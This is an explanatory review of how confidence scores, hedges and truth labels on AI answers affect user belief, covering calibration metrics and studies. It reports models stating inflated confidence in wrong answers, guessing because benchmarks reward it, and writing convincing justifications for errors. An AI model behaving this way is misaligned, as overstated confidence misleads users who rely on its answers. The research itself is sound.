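# How displayed confidence and truthfulness labels on AI answers shape user belief

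## Confidence displays, truth labels and how their effects are measured

Chatbots and AI search tools write about as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so designers have tried to give readers other ways to judge an answer. A confidence display is any number, phrase, tag or colour that shows how likely an AI answer is to be correct. A truth label marks a claim as, for example, "false", "disputed" or "verified". Designers hope that both will help readers believe correct answers, doubt wrong ones, and spend their checking time where it is useful.

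Confidence displays and truth labels are older than chatbots. Weather forecasters give the chance of rain as a percentage, social media companies have attached fact-checkers' verdicts to posts, and engineers build alarms that warn pilots of possible faults. Psychologists had studied how people respond to all of these before the same question arose for large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate a chatbot's text.

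### The kinds of marker

Take the answer "The Loire, at 1,006 km, is the longest river in France." An interface could mark it in any of these ways:

| Marker | What the reader sees | What the marker applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The Loire, at 1,006 km, is the longest river in France. *Confidence: 85%* | The whole answer |
| High/low tag | The Loire, at 1,006 km, is the longest river in France. *High confidence* | The whole answer |
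| Hedge | I'm fairly sure that the Loire, at 1,006 km, is the longest river in France. | Whatever the sentence covers |
| Highlighted words | The Loire, at **1,006 km** (shaded red), is the longest river in France. | One figure |
| Truth verdict | The Loire, at 1,006 km, is the longest river in France. *Verified* | The claim |
| Source badge | The Loire, at 1,006 km, is the longest river in France. *Source: river atlas* | Where support for the claim may be found |
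| General disclaimer | The Loire, at 1,006 km, is the longest river in France. *AI can make mistakes.* | Every answer the product gives |

Confidence can be displayed as a percentage, a tag, a verbal hedge or a highlight, and each makes a different kind of claim. Anyone who keeps a record of the answers can test a percentage, while a tag hides the cut-off between "high" and "low". A hedge such as "fairly sure" may mean 60% to one reader and 85% to another. Experiments tend to use stock phrases as hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), models were made to open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The rest of the explanation often expressed doubt too, for example by saying that further research might be needed. Numbers are also open to interpretation. *When Should I Trust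 This?* (Augenstein, 2026), which combined 8 interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment on 5,151, found that people interpret AI confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways.

Displays also differ in how finely they divide an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) built three versions of the same medical answers. The first gave the whole answer a single score, shown as a bar whose red portion grew with uncertainty. The second split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, gave each a score, and showed them as a diagram of linked nodes. The third shaded individual words in red, with darker shades for more doubtful words, and readers could move a threshold to hide the fainter shading. All three showed uncertainty rather than confidence, so a bar at 15% corresponds to 85% confidence in the table above.

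A truth verdict usually needs evidence from outside the answer. Google came close to offering the general public one in its chatbot, Gemini. According to Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, as of October 2024, a button under each response ran a web search and coloured the statements by the result. Green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, which is a weaker claim than "true". Orange meant that the search had found either content likely to differ from the statement or nothing relevant. A statement with no colour either had too little information behind it or wasn't factual.

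The orange highlight was a flag, a mark warning that a claim may be wrong. The uncoloured statements were unmarked claims, meaning they had no flag or truth label where other claims had one. Readers had to decide for themselves what the missing colour meant, because nothing on the statement showed whether it could not be checked or contained nothing to check.

### What the main products show in late 2026

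By October 2026, Google's help page no longer mentioned the colours. *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes a Sources button and links within the text, and notes that some responses have neither.

AI products now commonly show source links and a reminder that AI makes mistakes. In a transparency note of 10 November on its Copilot assistant, Microsoft (2026) states that answers drawing on the web have hyperlinked citations below them and that the interface reminds users that Copilot can make mistakes. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes supporting links and warns that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, "can and will make mistakes". Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports more links inside the responses and new subscription labels. In a 2025 help article, Perplexity, an AI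 search company, described numbered citations on every answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic leave much of the checking to users. ChatGPT cites sources when it searches the web, but OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that "Confidence isn't reliability" and that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* advises people to review the sources Claude cites and to scrutinise any high-stakes advice.

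These companies describe source badges and general disclaimers, not a percentage or a high/low tag on each answer. The closest thing to a score comes from NewsGuard, a third party that rates the reliability of news sites. It shows its subscribers a trust score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites; TASS, the Russian state news agency, has 15 out of 100. The score applies to the publisher, though, and an unreliable publisher can still be right about a particular fact.

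Verbal confidence is the confidence display that people actually encounter, because the model writes hedges into its answers without needing a special feature. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot reply and the user's next message, from conversations up to October 2025. Using word-matching, they found uncertain language in 62% of replies from xAI's chatbot Grok. Across the replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

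That contrast is probably overstated. One reviewer checked a small sample of the authority matches and found that about two-thirds were correct, which would lower the 31.9% to roughly 21%. The saved conversations also seem to be missing links that users saw on screen, since only 0.5% of Perplexity's replies contain a written-out web address even though the product cites sources on every answer. Replies probably do sound sourced more often than they offer a source, but the size of that gap on users' screens is unclear.

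### Belief, trust, reliance and self-confidence

Suppose a quiz asks for the longest river in France and a chatbot answers "the Loire, 85%". The number could affect the reader in at least four ways.

- **Belief** is the probability the reader gives to this answer being right.
- **Trust** is an attitude towards the chatbot, which the reader brings to the next question as well.
- **Reliance** is acting on the answer, here by writing down "Loire".
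- **Self-confidence** is how sure the reader is of their own answer, whatever the chatbot's was.

Belief is the easiest to measure because researchers can ask people about it directly. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question with the model's answer and explanation, then asked them for the probability that the answer was correct. The timing of this rating matters a good deal. In Augenstein's experiment, confidence and source indicators shifted people's first impressions, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the response was correct.

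Studies do not always separate trust from reliance. Biswas and Lin follow human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavioural choice. Villavicencio and colleagues count both questionnaires and the rate at which people agree with the AI among the measures of trust, although agreement is behaviour and so is closer to reliance. A finding that a display "increased trust" may therefore be based on questionnaire answers or on agreement rates.

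The distinction matters because people can doubt an answer and still be right to use it when they have nothing better to go on. Steyvers and colleagues also had participants answer multiple-choice questions with a model's help. The models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, are both long superseded and were right about half the time on the questions chosen. Participants still picked the model's answer in 82% of cases. This was reasonable because most of them had no expertise in the subjects. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

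People's confidence in their own answers can also change when their agreement with the AI does not. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading individual words raised agreement. Scores for the whole answer or for each step did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers, an effect that a study measuring only agreement would have missed.

### The advice experiment

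To observe reliance, researchers usually borrow a set-up that psychologists call the judge-advisor paradigm. The participant is the judge, the AI is the advisor, and the judge has the last word. In its fuller form the experiment runs as follows:

1. The participant answers a question alone, and often rates their confidence in that answer.
2. The AI's answer appears. Some participants, chosen at random, see it with a marker, and the others see it without one.
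3. The participant answers again, and may rate their confidence a second time.

The first answer does most of the work. Someone who wrote "Loire" both before and after the advice agrees with the AI but has shown no sign of relying on it. Someone who moved from "Seine" to "Loire" has relied on it, and the share of people who switch in this way gives a simple measure. For numerical answers researchers can compute the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the AI's figure that the person travelled:

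$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

If a participant first estimates the Loire's length at 800 km, sees the AI's answer of 1,006 km and revises the estimate to 903 km, the weight of advice is 103/206, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

Because experimenters know which AI answers are correct, they can also distinguish overreliance (following wrong answers) from underreliance (rejecting right ones). A marker that makes people warier of every answer reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a fall in agreement doesn't by itself show that the marker helps. The evidence is better if people agree less with wrong answers without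 agreeing less with right ones.

Asking for a first answer has drawbacks, because people may defend an answer they have committed to, and few chatbot users write down a guess before they ask. Comparing groups is another way to measure a marker's effect. Villavicencio and colleagues randomly assigned 192 people to one of the three uncertainty displays or to a version without any, and gave everyone the same eight difficult medical questions with answers generated in advance. Participants could open the links provided or search the web, so the study recorded checking as well as agreement, accuracy and confidence.

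Four of the eight AI answers in that study were wrong by design. Steyvers and colleagues likewise picked questions to cover the range of model confidence, which left GPT-3.5 with 55% correct on its set. Researchers need many errors to observe overreliance, but this means the share of wrong answers that participants follow does not estimate how often people go wrong in ordinary use.

Conversation records avoid this artificiality but lack most of the measurements. Biswas and Lin sorted users' next messages into accepting, checking ("What is your source?") and challenging ("The notice says Monday"), and found checking or challenging in 28.7% of qualifying exchanges. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who silently verified an answer and one who believed it without checking can both count as accepting.

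### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a reader should follow a confidence display depends on the display's calibration and discrimination. A display is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers at that level that are correct, so about 70% of the answers shown at 70% confidence should be right. It discriminates well if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

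The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In the form that Steyvers and colleagues use,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and conf and acc the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. Zero is perfect. Because of the absolute value, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

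For discrimination the usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). Despite the name, no curve is needed to understand it. Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random: AUC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence. It is 1 when every correct answer outranks every incorrect one and 0.5 when confidence does no better than a coin toss. With $C_i$ for the confidence of a correct answer and $C_j$ for that of an incorrect one,

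$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{correct}}\,N_{\text{incorrect}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the second term, so that ties earn nothing. Ties are rare among a model's raw probabilities, but a display that shows only a few round numbers produces a great many, and the standard convention then counts each as half.

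Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It shows 60 of them at 90%, and 54 of those are correct. It shows the other 40 at 70%, and 20 of those are correct. The first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is 20 points overconfident, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.70 - 0.50| = 0.08$$

The AUC calculation pairs each of the 74 correct answers with each of the 26 incorrect ones, giving 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs. The correct answer has the higher figure in 54 × 20 = 1,080 pairs, the two figures tie in 54 × 6 + 20 × 20 = 724, and the incorrect answer has the higher figure in the remaining 120. Each tie counts as half, so AUC is (1,080 + 362)/1,924, or about 0.75.

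If the chatbot instead shows 74% confidence on all 100 answers, ECE falls to 0 because exactly 74 are correct. The display is then perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, but every pair of right and wrong answers is tied, so AUC falls to 0.5 and readers cannot use the display to decide which answers to doubt. A general disclaimer has the same limitation. It may change how cautious readers are overall, but it appears on right and wrong answers alike, so readers cannot use it to find the errors.

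It would have been better to keep the two groups and relabel the 70% answers as 50%. ECE would again be 0, and AUC would stay at 0.75 because it depends only on the order of the figures. A reader who has time to check only 40 answers, and picks those with the lower figure, would find 20 of the 26 errors. If every answer were labeled 74%, the same reader would have to choose at random and could expect to find about ten.

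Calibration and AUC can also be measured for readers, using their stated beliefs in place of the model's confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration between the model's confidence and readers' confidence in its answers, and the discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. For GPT-3.5, Steyvers and colleagues found an AUC of 0.751 for the model's internal confidence and 0.589 for people who had seen only its ordinary explanations, without a confidence display.

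## Where the displayed confidence comes from and how accurate it is

The AUC of 0.751 for GPT-3.5 came from the model's internal probabilities, which chatbot users never see. Researchers mainly use four methods to get a confidence value that can be displayed, and these methods can give very different values for the same answer.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence value

Suppose someone asks a chatbot "How long is the Loire?" and it answers "1,006 km". This example uses real methods but invented figures.

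The method that takes the least computation is to read the model's token probabilities. An LLM produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. If the answer was "1,006" and the model gave "1" a probability of 0.80, the comma 0.99 and "006" 0.60, the whole answer had a probability of 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.48. Much of the remaining 0.52 belongs to other lengths, such as 1,012 km, but some belongs to answers that begin with "About" and give much the same length, so the 0.48 depends partly on how the answer is worded.

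Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single digit or letter. Researchers can then correct the probabilities by temperature scaling. They divide the model's raw score for each option by a constant $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{chosen}}/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{\ell_k/T}}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the raw score of option $k$. Researchers pick the $T$ that gives the lowest calibration error on a separate set of questions. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its top choice.

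Another method, P(True), puts the question and the answer into a new prompt and asks the model whether the answer is true. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "True", for example 0.85. Wording affects this score less, but the model is judging its own answer.

Sampling takes more computation. One asks the question again, say ten times, and has a second model judge which of the new answers contradict the original:

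$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{samples that contradict the answer}}{\text{all samples}}$$

If seven of ten sampled answers give 1,006 km or "about 1,000 km" and the other three give 1,012 or 1,020 km, the value is 0.70. The value measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "95%", or as a phrase. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers hide the token probabilities.

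The same answer could therefore be shown with 48%, 85%, 70% or 95% confidence. Telling which figure is best requires a record of many answers checked against the truth.

Real models can be just as inconsistent. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, asked OLMo2 13B, a small open model, who directed *Two of Us*. Given a plain prompt, it named Bruce Beresford without any hedge, so someone who saw only that answer would not have known that others were likely to differ. When prompted to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb" and added that it could not be certain. Five samples from a fine-tuned version of the model named four more directors.

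### Which methods separate right answers from wrong ones

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) ran all four methods on the same models. The table gives their results for two open models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. They trained a small model on human ratings to give each hedge a numerical score.

| Method | Qwen3-235B: ECE | Qwen3-235B: AUC | gpt-oss-120b: ECE | gpt-oss-120b: AUC |
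|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Stated number | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Hedges, ordinary prompt | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Hedges, prompt that asks for them | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Token probabilities and sample agreement separate correct from incorrect answers reasonably well for both models. No method is well calibrated, since even the one with the lowest ECE in the table has an average gap of 19 points between confidence and accuracy. Hedges that the models write unprompted are nearly useless here.

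Among the closed models in the study, the better way of asking for confidence differed between models. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges had an AUC of 0.82 when the prompt asked for them, while its stated numbers had an AUC of 0.49. For GPT-5, the AUC was 0.53 for hedges and 0.72 for numbers. A designer would have to test each model separately, and probably again after each update.

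### Stated confidence and the choice to commit

A poor AUC shows that stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness, but not what it follows instead. In June 2026 a researcher at Google DeepMind proposed an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, put four models that answer directly and four that reason first through three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
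2. A separate prompt shows the model its answer and asks for its confidence, either as one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100.
3. A further prompt shows the answer again and asks the model to choose between giving it to a user and abstaining with "I don't know".

The first two steps include no mention of the third, so Kumaran could compute two AUCs from the same confidence values. One measures how well the values separate right answers from wrong ones, and the other measures how well they separate the answers the model later gave from those it withheld.

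Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format. In the four models that answer directly, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68. Token probabilities in those models predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, and predicted the later choice about equally well.

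The gap could arise simply because the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cut-off. Confidence would then predict abstention very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this by removing from the stated confidence whatever token probabilities could account for, which should leave only noise if this explanation is right. For the ten-phrase scale, the remainder still predicted abstention in every case, with a median AUC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When he instead removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted correctness, with a median AUC of 0.69.

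He also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4, an open Google model, just after it had answered and before any prompt about abstaining. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted, with an AUC of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain. A similar classifier for whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. When he shifted the activity in the direction associated with low stated confidence, the model abstained more often, which suggests that this activity affects abstention, at least in that model.

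So a stated 95% is better evidence that the model would stand by its answer than that the answer is right. Stated confidence still usually beats chance at picking out correct answers, and for models that reason before answering, there may be no replacement that takes little compute. By the time such a model writes its answer, the reasoning has largely settled it, so the token probabilities are close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make for these models.

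### Whether hedging words have stable meanings

Hedges might be useful even if models don't use them as people do. If "perhaps" always went with about 60% agreement among a model's repeated answers, readers or software could learn to translate it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026) tested whether hedges are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. It measured the model's internal confidence in each sentence as the share of repeated samples that did not contradict it. It then defined a hedge's meaning as the average internal confidence of the sentences that contained it.

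These meanings held up fairly well on new questions from the same set. For GPT-5, a hedge's average differed from the internal confidence of the sentences containing it by 0.11 on the same set and by 0.26 on a different set. Across the 13 models, the difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on the same set and from 0.12 to 0.29 on different ones.

The hedges also had similar meanings. Internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, but the averages for different hedges had a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of their mean. When Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, the rankings of hedges on different question sets had a correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. For most models, then, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has.

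Newer models don't clearly do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors in the study, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges were also among the closest to one another in meaning, which makes it easier to predict what each one means.

Liu and Cohan told models to use at most one hedge per sentence, and only when uncertain, so models may hedge differently in everyday chat. They also compared hedges with the consistency of a model's answers rather than their truth, so a model could get a perfect score and still be confidently wrong.

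### How well calibrated the models of 2026 are

Calibration varies a great deal between models, even between models from the same company. The most recent broad comparison, from July, is by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*. They asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored the stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

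$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a perfectly calibrated model that was right on half the questions and always stated 50% would still score 0.25. But Flash-Lite was also miscalibrated, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues attribute most of that to severe overconfidence on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from well-known texts, two of the four kinds of question.

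There is less evidence for later models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a set of financial documents, asking each question three times. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, and was right on 82.9%. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence and was right on 89.4%.

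Sánchez sorted the answers into four bands of stated confidence. If an interface showed those bands as tags, every GPT-5.6 Sol answer would have the same tag, so the tags wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.5). The Fable 5 tags would have an AUC of about 0.72, although that estimate is based on only 13 wrong answers. Fable 5 was also less reliable below the top band, with 65% of answers correct where it stated 80 to 89% confidence.

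The automatic grader in that study sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the real overconfidence is probably smaller than these figures. Placing the relevant documents among irrelevant ones made both models more overconfident, which matters because people seldom give a chatbot only the files it needs.

The largest recent gap between stated confidence and accuracy is in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed unclear or already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Some of this gap was to be expected, because selecting problems with high estimates tends to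 select overestimates. The model also made its estimates before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

The estimates were still useful for ranking problems. Their AUC was 0.714, and the model solved 23.5% of the problems where its estimate was at least 75%, compared with 7.1% of the rest. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

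### Why models overstate their confidence

Models answer confidently partly because of how developers grade them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining would score higher.

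Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of the benchmarks developers compete on reward guessing in this way. They want to change how those benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave the main incentive in place. They trace the errors to an earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text and cannot always distinguish true statements from false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

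Tests that count only right answers explain why models guess better than they explain why a model states 98% confidence. These tests ignore the stated number, so they neither reward nor penalize overconfidence. The Brier score does penalize it. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it always states 70% confidence, and about 0.29 if it always states 98%.

A second cause may be training on human preferences. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. If people rate hedged answers lower, as a 2024 study found, the reward model will tend to give confident text higher scores whether or not it is right, and the chatbot will learn to produce it. This mechanism is plausible, but how much it contributes is uncertain. Kumaran suggests that such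 training may reward a cautious or confident style without tying it to correctness, but his experiments did not test this.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, attribute overconfidence to training data, conversational context and training for helpfulness. They found that five commercial models' use of uncertainty expressions depended heavily on context and subject, so a model that hedges well in one setting may not do so in another. The models' calibration errors were as high as 44%.

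### Training models to hedge faithfully

Since sample agreement is fairly informative but expensive, several groups have tried to train models to express it directly. Eikema and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question.
2. Measure how far each answer agrees with the others.
3. Add a hedge to match, such as "possible" for agreement of about 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90.
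4. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers, so that it learns to produce a suitable hedge in a single attempt.

The match between OLMo2 13B's hedges and sample agreement initially scored 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. A prompt asking the model to express uncertainty raised the score to only 0.58. Training raised it to 0.78, and the gain carried over to two other question sets. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points compared with the ordinary prompt. Preparing the data took 15 hours and fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on one processor, so computing time is not much of an obstacle for a small model.

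The resulting sentences can be strange. For the *Two of Us* question, the trained model wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley is the model's best guess and "unlikely" expresses its low confidence, but most people would read the sentence as a denial. About a third of the model's answers on the main test set used "impossible". A product would need different wording, or would have to abstain when confidence is this low.

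Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way, using 8,000 hedged answers to 200 SimpleQA questions. The AUC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on a different set of questions, and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On other SimpleQA questions, the AUC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and ECE stayed above 0.75. The model answers very few of those questions correctly, and sample agreement was also badly overconfident on them, with an ECE of 0.49.

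Both methods teach the model to report how consistent its answers are. Tao and colleagues had other models write the training sentences from the correct answers, whereas Eikema and colleagues' method needs no answer key. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. If all ten samples contain the same error, the training teaches the model to describe that error as certain.

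## How people read confidence from wording, tone and length

Hedges that accurately reflect a model's uncertainty are useful only if readers understand them. Few answers come with a confidence score or truthfulness label, so readers usually have to judge from the text alone how likely an answer is to be right, and they are not very good at it.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

The calibration gap and the discrimination gap come from Steyvers and colleagues, who recruited 301 people online in the United States. Each participant rated 40 of a model's answers based on its explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

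Of the 301 participants, 122 saw the model's default explanations and 179 saw explanations with hedges added. The table shows the results. The rows for matched hedges come from a simulation described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC: model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched hedges | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
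| ECE: model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: readers, matched hedges | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also believed the models far too often. For GPT-4o, readers were almost as well calibrated as the model (a gap of 0.024), but they were worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination gap of 0.188, the largest among the three models.

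Participants who felt knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging answers. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, with no real evidence of a difference. Few participants were experts. The median participant expected to get between 30% and 45% right, depending on the topic, so these results may not apply to a physicist judging answers about physics.

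The way the explanations were produced may be part of the problem. Steyvers and colleagues gave each model its own answer and asked it to justify that answer, so wrong answers came with justifications too. They suggest that a model that has already given an answer tends to continue with text that makes the answer look likely, much as people talk up a choice they have already made. This conjecture may fit current reasoning models less well, because they do much of their reasoning before they answer.

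All three models are old, and how far readers overestimate a model depends on how often it is wrong and how it writes, both of which have changed since. The selected questions were also unusually hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 63% of its trivia questions right but 85% of the larger sample they came from, so a reader who always assumed it was right would do much better in ordinary use. The sizes of the gaps therefore shouldn't be applied to a 2026 model. How readers react to a hedge or a long explanation depends more on them than on the model, so those findings are more likely to hold.

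### Longer explanations are more convincing

The 179 participants in the second group saw nine kinds of explanation, which combined three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones had a median of 34. The shortest explanations gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is A."

People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare sentence. The evidence for both differences was strong. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in effect as if they didn't, and over 100 times as likely if short explanations and the bare sentence differed as if they didn't.

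Adding a hundred words raised people's belief in both right and wrong answers but did not help them find the errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers consider moderate evidence of no difference.

Steyvers and colleagues think readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. They also point out that people tend to prefer longer explanations, so training on human preferences could make answers longer, and therefore more convincing, without making them more accurate.

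### Hedges that match the model's confidence

Hedges had a strong effect as well. Participants gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began with "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure", and this held for every model. But the researchers had attached the hedges regardless of the model's real confidence. To estimate what accurate hedges would do, they ran a simulation:

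1. Different participants had seen the same question with different hedges.
2. A rule now picked the hedge that fitted the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5 it picked "not sure" up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" from there to 0.75, and "sure" above that.
3. The researchers kept only the ratings from participants who happened to have seen the hedge that the rule picked.

In these ratings, readers' AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, which closed about one-third to two-thirds of the discrimination gap. The calibration gap also narrowed. For GPT-4o, which was underconfident on these questions, readers were then better calibrated than the model.

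These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings used to measure them. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 rather than 0.694, still above the 0.589 for default explanations. On the other hand, no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were reliable throughout, so nobody could learn to trust them. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure.

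When the hedge matched the model's confidence, participants' judgement improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. This is probably because they had no better source of information, which would also explain why they agreed with the model so often. If a model gives its answer a 40% chance of being right and the other three options 20% each, a reader who knows nothing else about the question should still pick the model's answer. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps when readers can look it up or leave the question open, but participants could do neither.

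### What readers take a probability word to mean

"Sure" clearly expresses more confidence than "not sure", but the strength of words like "likely" and "possible" is harder to judge. Psychologists have spent more than half a century asking people what numbers they attach to these words.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) ran a recent version of this experiment with 94 people. The researchers put 14 phrases from earlier studies by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues into sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." Participants estimated, in steps of five percentage points, how probable Maria thought it was. Since they knew nothing about Maria's boss, their answers should reflect the meaning of the phrase and not their own views about the pets.

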